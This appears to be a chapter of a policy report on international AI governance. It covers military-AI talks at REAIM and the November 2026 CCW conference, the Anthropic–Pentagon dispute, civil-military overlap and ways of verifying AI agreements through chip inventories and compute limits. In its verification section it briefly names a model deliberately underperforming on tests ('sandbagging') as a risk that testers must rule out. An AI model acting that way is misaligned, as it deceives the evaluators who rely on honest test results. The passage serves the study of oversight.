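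Governments have also formed smaller groups. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of government AI safety institutes. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. Their specialists have jointly tested AI models in several languages, which makes the network one of the few multilateral bodies whose members do technical work together. It has continued under Trump, though its members dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025 and now emphasise measurement and evaluation.

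China is not a member, but in February 2025 it set up a counterpart to the institutes, an association of existing Chinese research bodies. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. China presents the organization as open to all, with special attention to developing countries that want AI but cannot build it. Countries could join both groups. The safety institutes mostly offer their members better tests, while China offers training, infrastructure and a say in the rules.

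Even so, the split means that China's testers are not involved as the network's members learn to get the same result when they run the same test on a model. If the US-China dialogue ever turns to testing, the two sides will probably have to start by reconciling methods they developed separately.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" that invited governments to develop national strategies for the responsible use of military AI. Israel attended but did not sign.

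At the same summit the United States published its own Political Declaration. It called on armies to review AI weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most dangerous uses, test systems properly, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The first draft also called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials removed that sentence before they opened the declaration for endorsement in November. By late 2024, 58 states had joined, but China and Russia had not.

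The nuclear sentence reappeared in the "blueprint for action" at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024. Sixty-one states endorsed the blueprint, but China, which had signed in The Hague, did not. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform it. The choice of partner may also have mattered, since Xi gave his promise directly to the American president rather than to a conference organised by American allies.

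At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final text. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

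Russia could vote on military AI at the UN General Assembly, which it could not do at REAIM. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution that affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked states for their views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Russia argued that discussion belonged in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, where every decision needs its consent. A follow-up resolution in 2025 called for informal exchanges among states in 2026, and this time the United States also voted against it. The exchanges took place, and Just Security describes them as a new forum on military AI, though they have no power to negotiate.

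### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks Russia preferred take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and a group of government experts has met since 2017.

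The members hold a review conference every five years. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, said that a minority including the United States and Russia held the majority "hostage" at the 2021 conference by refusing steps towards new law. In 2023 the members asked the experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument by 2026. According to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), the experts could meet for only ten days a year and had to adopt their report by consensus.

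The experts finished on the night of 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, their chairman had led them to agree on a set of elements for a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would bind states. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had accepted a definition of these weapons. They also agreed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

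The report was weaker than most states wanted. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the United States and Russia were among those that insisted on cuts. The final version no longer covers the design and development of weapons, so a government could build a system for years before any rule applied to it. It refers only to the laws of war, not to international law in general, which leaves out most police use. It also omits ethics and any mention of whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. Engineers would have had to test for those qualities, so cutting them probably removed most of what an inspector could have checked.

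Even so, supporters of a treaty thought they had enough to begin. In its working paper for the session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had already called the draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. At a forum in New York later that month, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, said the rules would have to assure states that restraint would not undermine their legitimate security interests, a condition that supporters of a treaty often neglect.

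### What each side wanted

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, a separate agreement attached to the CCW. They wanted to finish negotiating it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Most of the other supporters would have accepted a 2028 deadline.

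The size of that majority depends on how one counts. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations, 70 of them CCW members, or just over half the membership. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure midway through the November conference. But Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

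The United States preferred voluntary norms. Its own policy requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and successive administrations have resisted the stricter-sounding phrase "meaningful human control". Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that Russia also cited an earlier paper at the conference, in which it had argued that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against defence interests.

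China has taken a position between the two camps. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed to ban only an "unacceptable" class of weapon with five features, including no human control at any stage and no means of being switched off. Few generals would want such a weapon, and the definition would let an army keep a drone that chose its own targets as long as an operator could call it back. Accounts of the November conference blame the United States and Russia, not China, for weakening the text. Because those two objected, China did not have to reveal how much it would accept.

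European governments disagreed more about how fast to move than about whether to have rules. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the leading seven. France and Germany have long favoured a two-tier approach, in which states would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, had to find a text that everyone would accept.

Peru also wants a treaty. By 2020, it was one of about 30 states that had called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and its region is unusually united on the subject. In 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for negotiations in a communiqué issued in Costa Rica, according to an ICRC statement from that year. Peru and its neighbours have little prospect of leading in these weapons, so they don't lose much by giving them up. This also means they have no restraint to offer Russia or the United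 States in return for theirs.

### How the text shrank

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with an argument about who could speak. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the usual practice of letting observer organisations speak. The EU was its main target. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms that the dispute disrupted the first day. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

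Russia and other states had used similar tactics before. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, had described states at earlier CCW meetings refusing to confirm the rules, excluding observers and insisting on informal sessions. The group thought this helped explain why nobody seemed eager to chair the 2026 conference.

The fullest account of the final days is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. It gives the successive versions of the central sentence.

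| Time | What the members would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; later, an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
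| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. Delegates also told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true or a bargaining tactic, since if one diplomat cannot make concessions, the others have to.

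At the meeting, the members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They postponed the decision on whether it would be binding until the drafting is finished.

The Swiss government called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant step forward". Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" but said the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had urged states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. The Red Cross, however, regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told AP that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

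Supporters of the result have a minor point, because the previous mandate was to prepare elements of an instrument and the new one is to prepare the instrument itself. Experts who draft one will have to negotiate its wording, whether or not they call it that. But the supporters lost the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, so any state can now argue that a list of good practices would fulfil the mandate.

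### What the consensus rule does

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any member can block a decision. Suppose mandates are scored from 0 (no further talks) to 10 (immediate negotiation of a ban). If 127 members would like an 8 and one will accept nothing above a 2, the result cannot be higher than 2. The 127 must then choose between 2 and 0, and will usually take the 2.

The bargaining therefore favours the states that mind failure least. Russia could accept having no mandate, but supporters of a treaty did not want more than a decade of talks to produce nothing, so they made one concession after another overnight. Earlier in the year, Belgium's delegates had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

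The same members will face the same choice again in 2028. A state that dislikes the experts' draft can refuse to make it binding or refuse to adopt it at all.

Supporters accept the consensus rule because it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. A ban on autonomous weapons that only Austria and Panama observed would protect few people. CCW members have also made law by consensus. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. Autonomous weapons may be harder to ban this way, because few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas drones have transformed the war in Ukraine.

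Russia fought over the word "negotiate" until half past three in the morning, even though a CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it. Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. Presumably Russian officials think a treaty would do them some harm even if they never signed it, perhaps by making autonomous weapons look illegitimate or by discouraging other countries from buying them.

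States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, who thinks they are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW remains blocked. His model is the Oslo Process, in which willing states banned cluster bombs in 2008 without the United States, China or Russia. The 1997 landmine treaty began in a similar way.

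The Arms Trade Treaty may be a better precedent, because a great power joined it late. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly a few days later, where it passed by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have the votes to try this. In autumn 2025, 156 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that urged the CCW to complete its work with a view to future negotiation. The United States and Russia voted against it. Stop Killer Robots argued afterwards that there was enough common ground to start talks at once "with all those who are willing".

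### Which wording rivals accept

Most of the texts that the United States and China both signed describe a danger or a benefit without saying who must do what, and leave each government to decide whether it is complying. Both countries also tend to support promises to help developing countries, since neither wants to be seen opposing them.

China stopped endorsing REAIM's texts when they became more specific, and the nuclear wording is a plausible reason. Specificity explains the American record less well. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement, which was vague, and voted against a UN resolution that only called for informal talks, but it then signed in New Delhi. It seems to object less to detail than to any suggestion that an international body should supervise AI. The change of president explains more of the American column in the table than changes in wording do.

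Russia's position has varied by forum. It let civilian texts through at the UN, opposed both resolutions on military AI, and accepted the Geneva mandate only after others had removed everything it objected to. Western hosts excluded it from REAIM, so it is unclear whether it would have signed the mild 2023 text.

The number of signatories can also be a misleading measure of an agreement's importance. The 35 states that signed in A Coruña included several with large armies and arms industries, as well as Ukraine, which was fighting a war with drones. Their agreement may matter more than a resolution on capacity-building that all UN members supported. But an agreement among American allies does little to restrain a race between the United States and China.

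### Has signing changed what anyone does?

The clearest effects are on the civilian side. After Bletchley, about 30 countries, including China, nominated experts for a regular scientific report on AI safety, and several governments set up safety institutes. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks before the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published their first such plan during the Paris summit or in the week or so before it. The promises were not binding, but outsiders could easily see who had kept them.

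There is much less evidence of change in armies. The Political Declaration largely matched rules that the Pentagon already had, so American forces could comply without doing anything new. Activists told AP that armed drones that can strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. No state has publicly given up such a weapon because of a REAIM text. A government might have done so quietly, but REAIM has no reporting system, so other states would not know.

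People who defend weak texts reply that norms take time, and the history of landmines gives them some support. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty, yet its forces used almost no antipersonnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In AI, human control over nuclear decisions was an American policy in 2022. A REAIM text included it in 2024, and China's president then promised a narrower version. Without the years of work on definitions and draft elements in Geneva, states that want a treaty would have to begin by arguing about what an autonomous weapon is.

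Norms can weaken too. The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all bound by the landmine treaty, decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need the mines.

The opposing argument is that talks replace action. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed to go on talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities", according to ABC News. The longer the talks take, the more armies will own autonomous weapons, train with them and plan around them. A ban in 2030 would require governments to scrap weapons, including some that a ban in 2026 would have stopped them from buying.

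This criticism is weaker for the United States and Russia. Neither was offering a binding treaty, so the weak mandate did not replace one. The 70 or so members that say they want to negotiate did have an alternative, and by accepting two more years of drafting they have probably postponed it until 2028.

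## Can civilian and military AI be brought under common rules?

Governments met in Geneva twice in 2026 to discuss AI, in July about civilian uses and in November about weapons. Neither meeting had a mandate to cover the other's subject. Laws on AI make much the same division.

### Where the rules stop

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, one of the most extensive civilian AI laws, exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by private contractors or armies. The exemption also applies when an army uses a civilian product for military purposes, but a company that sells one system to both civilian and military customers must still comply.

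In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty excludes national defence. Governments need not apply it to national security either, though they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The UN resolution that created the Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 confines the panel to the "non-military domain".

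Some of the reasons for leaving out military AI are legal. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute has excluded defence since 1949. The preamble to the AI Act adds that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. Other reasons are practical. France pressed for a broad exemption, and few armies want to show secret systems to civilian regulators or accept limits that their enemies do not share. The UN General Assembly created its AI panel without a vote. If the panel's mandate had covered armies, Russia could not have blocked it but would probably have voted against it, as it did against the Assembly's resolutions on military AI. The panel would then have started without the support of every member.

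China similarly separates civilian and military rules. Its cybersecurity and data laws leave military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover only services offered to the public.

Most of these exemptions depend on how a system is used, so a law can stop applying to a model even if no one changes its code.

### How the same technology serves both

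American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2025 Anthropic provided them with Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and then agreed to supply it to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts too. Military contractors also built Claude into their own products.

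A user's needs do not always match its sector. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, because of safeguards meant for the general public. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations.

Hardware and people also move between the civilian and military sectors. UN News reported in July 2026 that powerful chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent computing power to businesses worldwide, have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned senior technologists from Meta, OpenAI and the software company Palantir as officers in its reserve.

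### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act,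 a 1950 law on directing private industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products the next day, and Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

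Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. By then the government had backed away from its main technical charge, that Anthropic could get into a deployed model through a back door, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a broader law from 2018. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the judges thought the Department could not go on using old ones for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that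 whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the label under the 2018 law remains in effect.

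The Pentagon has other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI accepted its terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, and by June the Pentagon was testing their models and Google's as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). It could keep using these suppliers even if Anthropic finally won its case, because Judge Lin agreed that it may choose any supplier it likes. The courts can therefore protect a company from punishment for setting limits on how its models are used, but they cannot make the military buy models with those limits.

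### China's military-civil fusion

American officials often cite China's policy of military-civil fusion as a reason to distrust civilian exchanges with Chinese laboratories. Xi made the policy a national strategy in 2015. It is meant to help the armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities, and the civilian economy benefit from military research. In 2020 the US State Department described it as a drive to build the world's most advanced military, partly through theft. The first Trump administration then barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that supported the policy.

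The Chinese military evidently buys AI from civilian companies, as the Pentagon does. In 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts came from outside the traditional state-owned defence industry, although the old state groups were still the leading suppliers. The notices do not show whether any company had a choice, and they leave out secret contracts.

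Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security that American officials had treated China's military-civil fusion as already achieved when it was still an ambition. They described bureaucratic barriers that kept many private Chinese companies out of defence work. Fusion may have gone further since then, because the paper predates the recent growth in military AI contracts.

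The two countries differ more clearly in how companies can respond to government demands. Chinese law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused its army and then sued. Yet Chinese officials can cite Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic as evidence that American civilian companies are also at their army's disposal. Because each government can now make this case about the other, any agreement confined to civilian AI will be harder to trust.

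### The NSA and the code-breaking research

In early December 2026, newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that makes and breaks codes, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause research on breaking encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The Trump administration asked for the pause, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company complied. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA has disputed the reports.

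In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

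VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the United States already has some common oversight of civilian and military AI, although no law sets out its terms. Anthropic was cooperating with one part of the Defense Department while another called it a risk.

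This arrangement draws on expertise that most civilian regulators lack, since few of them could judge a new attack on encryption. But an agency that breaks codes may want to keep a weakness secret so that it can exploit it, and Chinese officials will assume that it does. Closer ties between the civilian and military sectors within one country can therefore make cooperation between countries harder. In this case the government did warn the public, and the newer encryption it recommended is an open standard, so Chinese banks can use it too.

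### Attempts to connect the sectors

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is trying to bring the civilian and military sectors together internationally. In summer 2026 it set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Few other projects on military AI have the support of all five countries (the REAIM summits never included Russia), but funding research commits a government to very little.

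The centre planned to open a forum on 22 October for governments, companies and researchers from every relevant sector. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do but more specific about a second project, a set of voluntary guidelines for industry. He argues that companies' decisions during design and development determine whether a military system will be reliable, predictable and lawful. UNIDIR therefore planned to consult software developers, subcontractors and investors as well as defence companies. Although the guidelines will be voluntary, an army or an investor could require a supplier to follow them by writing them into a contract.

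Technical agencies have gone further, though only within countries or among friendly ones. In November 2024 the American AI safety institute, a civilian body, formed a task force to test models for dangers to national security. The task force included the Defense Department, the NSA and the national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. A year earlier, cybersecurity agencies from 18 countries, not including China or Russia, had endorsed joint guidance on building AI systems securely. Security is the easiest subject to cooperate on because thieves use the same methods to steal civilian and military models.

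Incident reporting is much less developed. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to EU officials, but armies have no equivalent duty. If soldiers discover a fault, the engineers who could fix it for everyone may never hear about it.

### An unreliable model

Suppose a company sells a model that interprets images, and a contractor builds it into software that searches drone footage for missile launchers. Officers then use the results to decide what to strike.

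The area they are watching contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. The model finds 90 of the launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 198, for launchers. It classifies about 98 per cent of all vehicles correctly, a figure that would look excellent in civilian marketing. Yet more than two-thirds of the 288 vehicles on its list are harmless. Then the company releases an update that makes the model worse at reading dusty images, and at first neither the company nor the army notices.

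Three designs for common rules would deal with this fault in different ways.

### One regime for both sectors

A single international body could regulate AI models regardless of who uses them, so nobody could escape the rules by calling a civilian system military. Developers would register each version, test it before release and report failures, and the body could suspend a faulty version for both hospitals and armies. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds armies and sends inspectors into civilian plants.

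A test before release might have caught the problem with dusty images, but it could not have measured how many trucks the model would mistake for launchers in this particular war. Inspectors would need the army's footage to measure that, and an army would have good reason to withhold it, since the footage would reveal what its sensors can see and which disguises fool them. A general would also be very unlikely to switch off a targeting system during a war on the orders of a body in which the enemy has a seat.

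Supporters can answer that the regime could cover only the development of a model, before anyone has decided how to use it, and leave warfare to the laws of war. This would remove much of the secrecy problem, but the regime could then do little about faults that appear in use. The political risk would also remain. Leaving armies out probably made the AI Act and the UN panel easier for governments to accept, and trying to include them could reduce support for the civilian rules.

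### Separate regimes with shared standards

The civilian and military sectors could adopt the same definitions of AI failure, test methods, incident forms and security measures, while each enforced them separately. Aviation already works in roughly this way. The Chicago Convention of 1944 applies only to civil aircraft, but governments that signed it must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for military ones. Many European military authorities have since modelled their airworthiness rules on the civilian ones.

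A relief agency that used the same model to find stranded lorries might notice the errors first. It would report the version number and the conditions, and the army's testers could then repeat the test on their own footage and withdraw the update without showing anything to civilians or foreigners. The army could send the agency a similar report without naming a place or a target. The most detailed reports would have to be limited to developers and registered users, because an enemy who learned that dust confuses the model could hide its launchers in dusty places.

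The obvious weakness is that the army evaluates its own systems. A commander who likes a system's speed could ignore a bad result, and the standard would then make a dangerous system look acceptable. Defenders of this design reply that armies want weapons that work, since a missile fired at a grain lorry is wasted. A shared test would also give military lawyers, auditors and legislators something definite to ask about. The reply is convincing for errors that hurt the army itself, but less so for errors that mostly kill foreign civilians.

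For rival states, this design has a large advantage over the other two. The United States and China could agree on what counts as a failure and how to test for it without either army letting in inspectors or depending on the other country's companies.

### Civilian rules that reach armies through suppliers

The third design works through the contract of sale. A supplier could disclose a model's known weaknesses, forbid certain uses or keep a right to suspend the service. Civilian law can require some of this disclosure. Under the AI Act, makers of general-purpose models must describe the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, and a defence contractor that buys the ordinary product gets the same information. Companies also sometimes act on their own. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the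 unit was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

Anthropic's two limits would not have applied to the faulty targeting model, because officers choose the targets, so the system is not autonomous, and it does not watch Americans. A supplier in Anthropic's position also could not have seen the errors for itself. It would have had to ask, and asking can create distrust. Bot Mutiny recounts that the Pentagon gave, as one reason for distrusting Anthropic, that an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

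Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals court, objects that a company should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". He has a point, because voters can remove a government that wages war badly but cannot remove a company's chief executive. But a legislature could write the limits itself and require every supplier to include them. No company would have a veto, and an army could not escape the limits by switching suppliers. Such a law would need the support of politicians, though, who in the United States at present are demanding the opposite.

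It would not bind foreign armies either. In 2024, researchers with ties to the Chinese military described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to stop them.

Suppliers may be more useful for warning armies than for restraining them. A law could require any developer that finds a serious fault to tell all its customers, including armies, and let them decide what to do. This requirement would fit easily with shared standards for incident reports. Under such a law, the officers in the example would have learned about the dusty images as soon as the company did, but an army running a downloaded copy might never hear of the fault.

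## Could rivals check that an AI agreement is being kept?

Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, even though the two had a contract and worked under the same laws. A government trying to check a rival's AI would have no contract or court to rely on, and the rival might be trying to deceive it. Whether it could succeed would depend mostly on what the rival had promised.

### Four promises, from easiest to hardest

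A promise to keep every training run under a limit is probably the easiest to check. A large run uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months, which leaves physical traces.

A promise to test each model before release is harder to check. The other side needs to know that the developer ran the tests honestly, that the model did not underperform on purpose ("sandbagging"), and that the released model is the one that passed. Even then, a developer could use an untested model inside the company and never release it.

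Incident reporting is even harder to check, because the reports a government receives do not show whether its rival has kept another incident quiet. The government would have to learn of that incident from its own networks, from spies or from insiders.

The hardest promise to check is that a human will make every decision to attack with a weapon, because keeping it depends on software inside a secret, mobile machine, and a technician can change that software in minutes.

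In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reached broadly similar conclusions. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. For detecting and responding to AI emergencies, their answer after five years was "maybe". For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Their optimism about data centres deserves some weight because they assumed difficult conditions, including training across many small sites and rapid progress in algorithms.

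*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking data centres into two problems. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Most individual tools help with only one of these problems.

### Finding the chips

To count AI chips, each government first lists its data centres and the serial numbers of the chips in them, and the other checks the list against sales and factory records. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN (2025), so its records would be a good place to begin. Inspectors then visit the sites to count the chips, read their identifiers and look for tampering, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares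 such visits to inspections under the START nuclear treaty and suggests cameras for continuous monitoring.

These visits would reveal missing chips and undeclared extra ones. They need no new technology, but the government being inspected must agree to let inspectors in. Its rival would then learn where its computing power is and how much it has, and could use that information to choose targets in a war. A government that wanted to cheat would keep some chips off its declared list by smuggling them, making them domestically or reporting them as broken. It could also use gaming chips, the most powerful of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues.

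Satellite images and electricity data can help find undeclared sites. Analysts look for buildings with heavy cooling equipment and large power connections that the owner's business doesn't explain. At a declared site, they can compare the electricity used with what the listed chips should need. A government can do some of this today without the rival's permission, and it reveals little about the rival that was not already visible. But the rival could put chips in a factory or on a military base that already uses a lot of power, or divide them among many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

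### How much could a country hide?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level above which an American executive order once required companies to report their models. The number of chips a secret run would need depends on several assumptions:

- Each chip resembles Nvidia's H100 and can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- Training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.
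- Each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.
- The country owns a million such chips. This is a round number, not an estimate for any real country.
- The hidden chips work without interruption on a single new model.

One chip then performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. To reach the limit in that time, the country needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

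They would draw about 41 megawatts, roughly as much as 34,000 American homes.

| Length of secret run | Chips needed | Power | Share of the country's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 megawatts | 9.6% |
| 100 days | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | 2.9% |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 11 megawatts | 0.8% |

Inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent of the country's chips to rule out a breach within 100 days, and more than 99 per cent to rule one out within a year. If the country owned ten million chips, it could hide the same run using a tenth as large a share of them. A cheat could also split one run into stages that each stay under the limit, unless the agreement adds up all the training behind a model.

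A lower limit gives more protection against better training methods but is harder to enforce. A 100-day training run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, about as much power as a large office building uses. Under the treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), monitoring would start far below 10²⁴ operations, so inspectors would have to track very small groups of chips.

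### Checking what the declared chips are doing

An operator that has declared all its chips might still run forbidden work on them. Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data from outsiders and lets the chip produce a signed statement about the software it is running. An inspector could check the statement without seeing the model. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually provide the most precise evidence of how chips are used.

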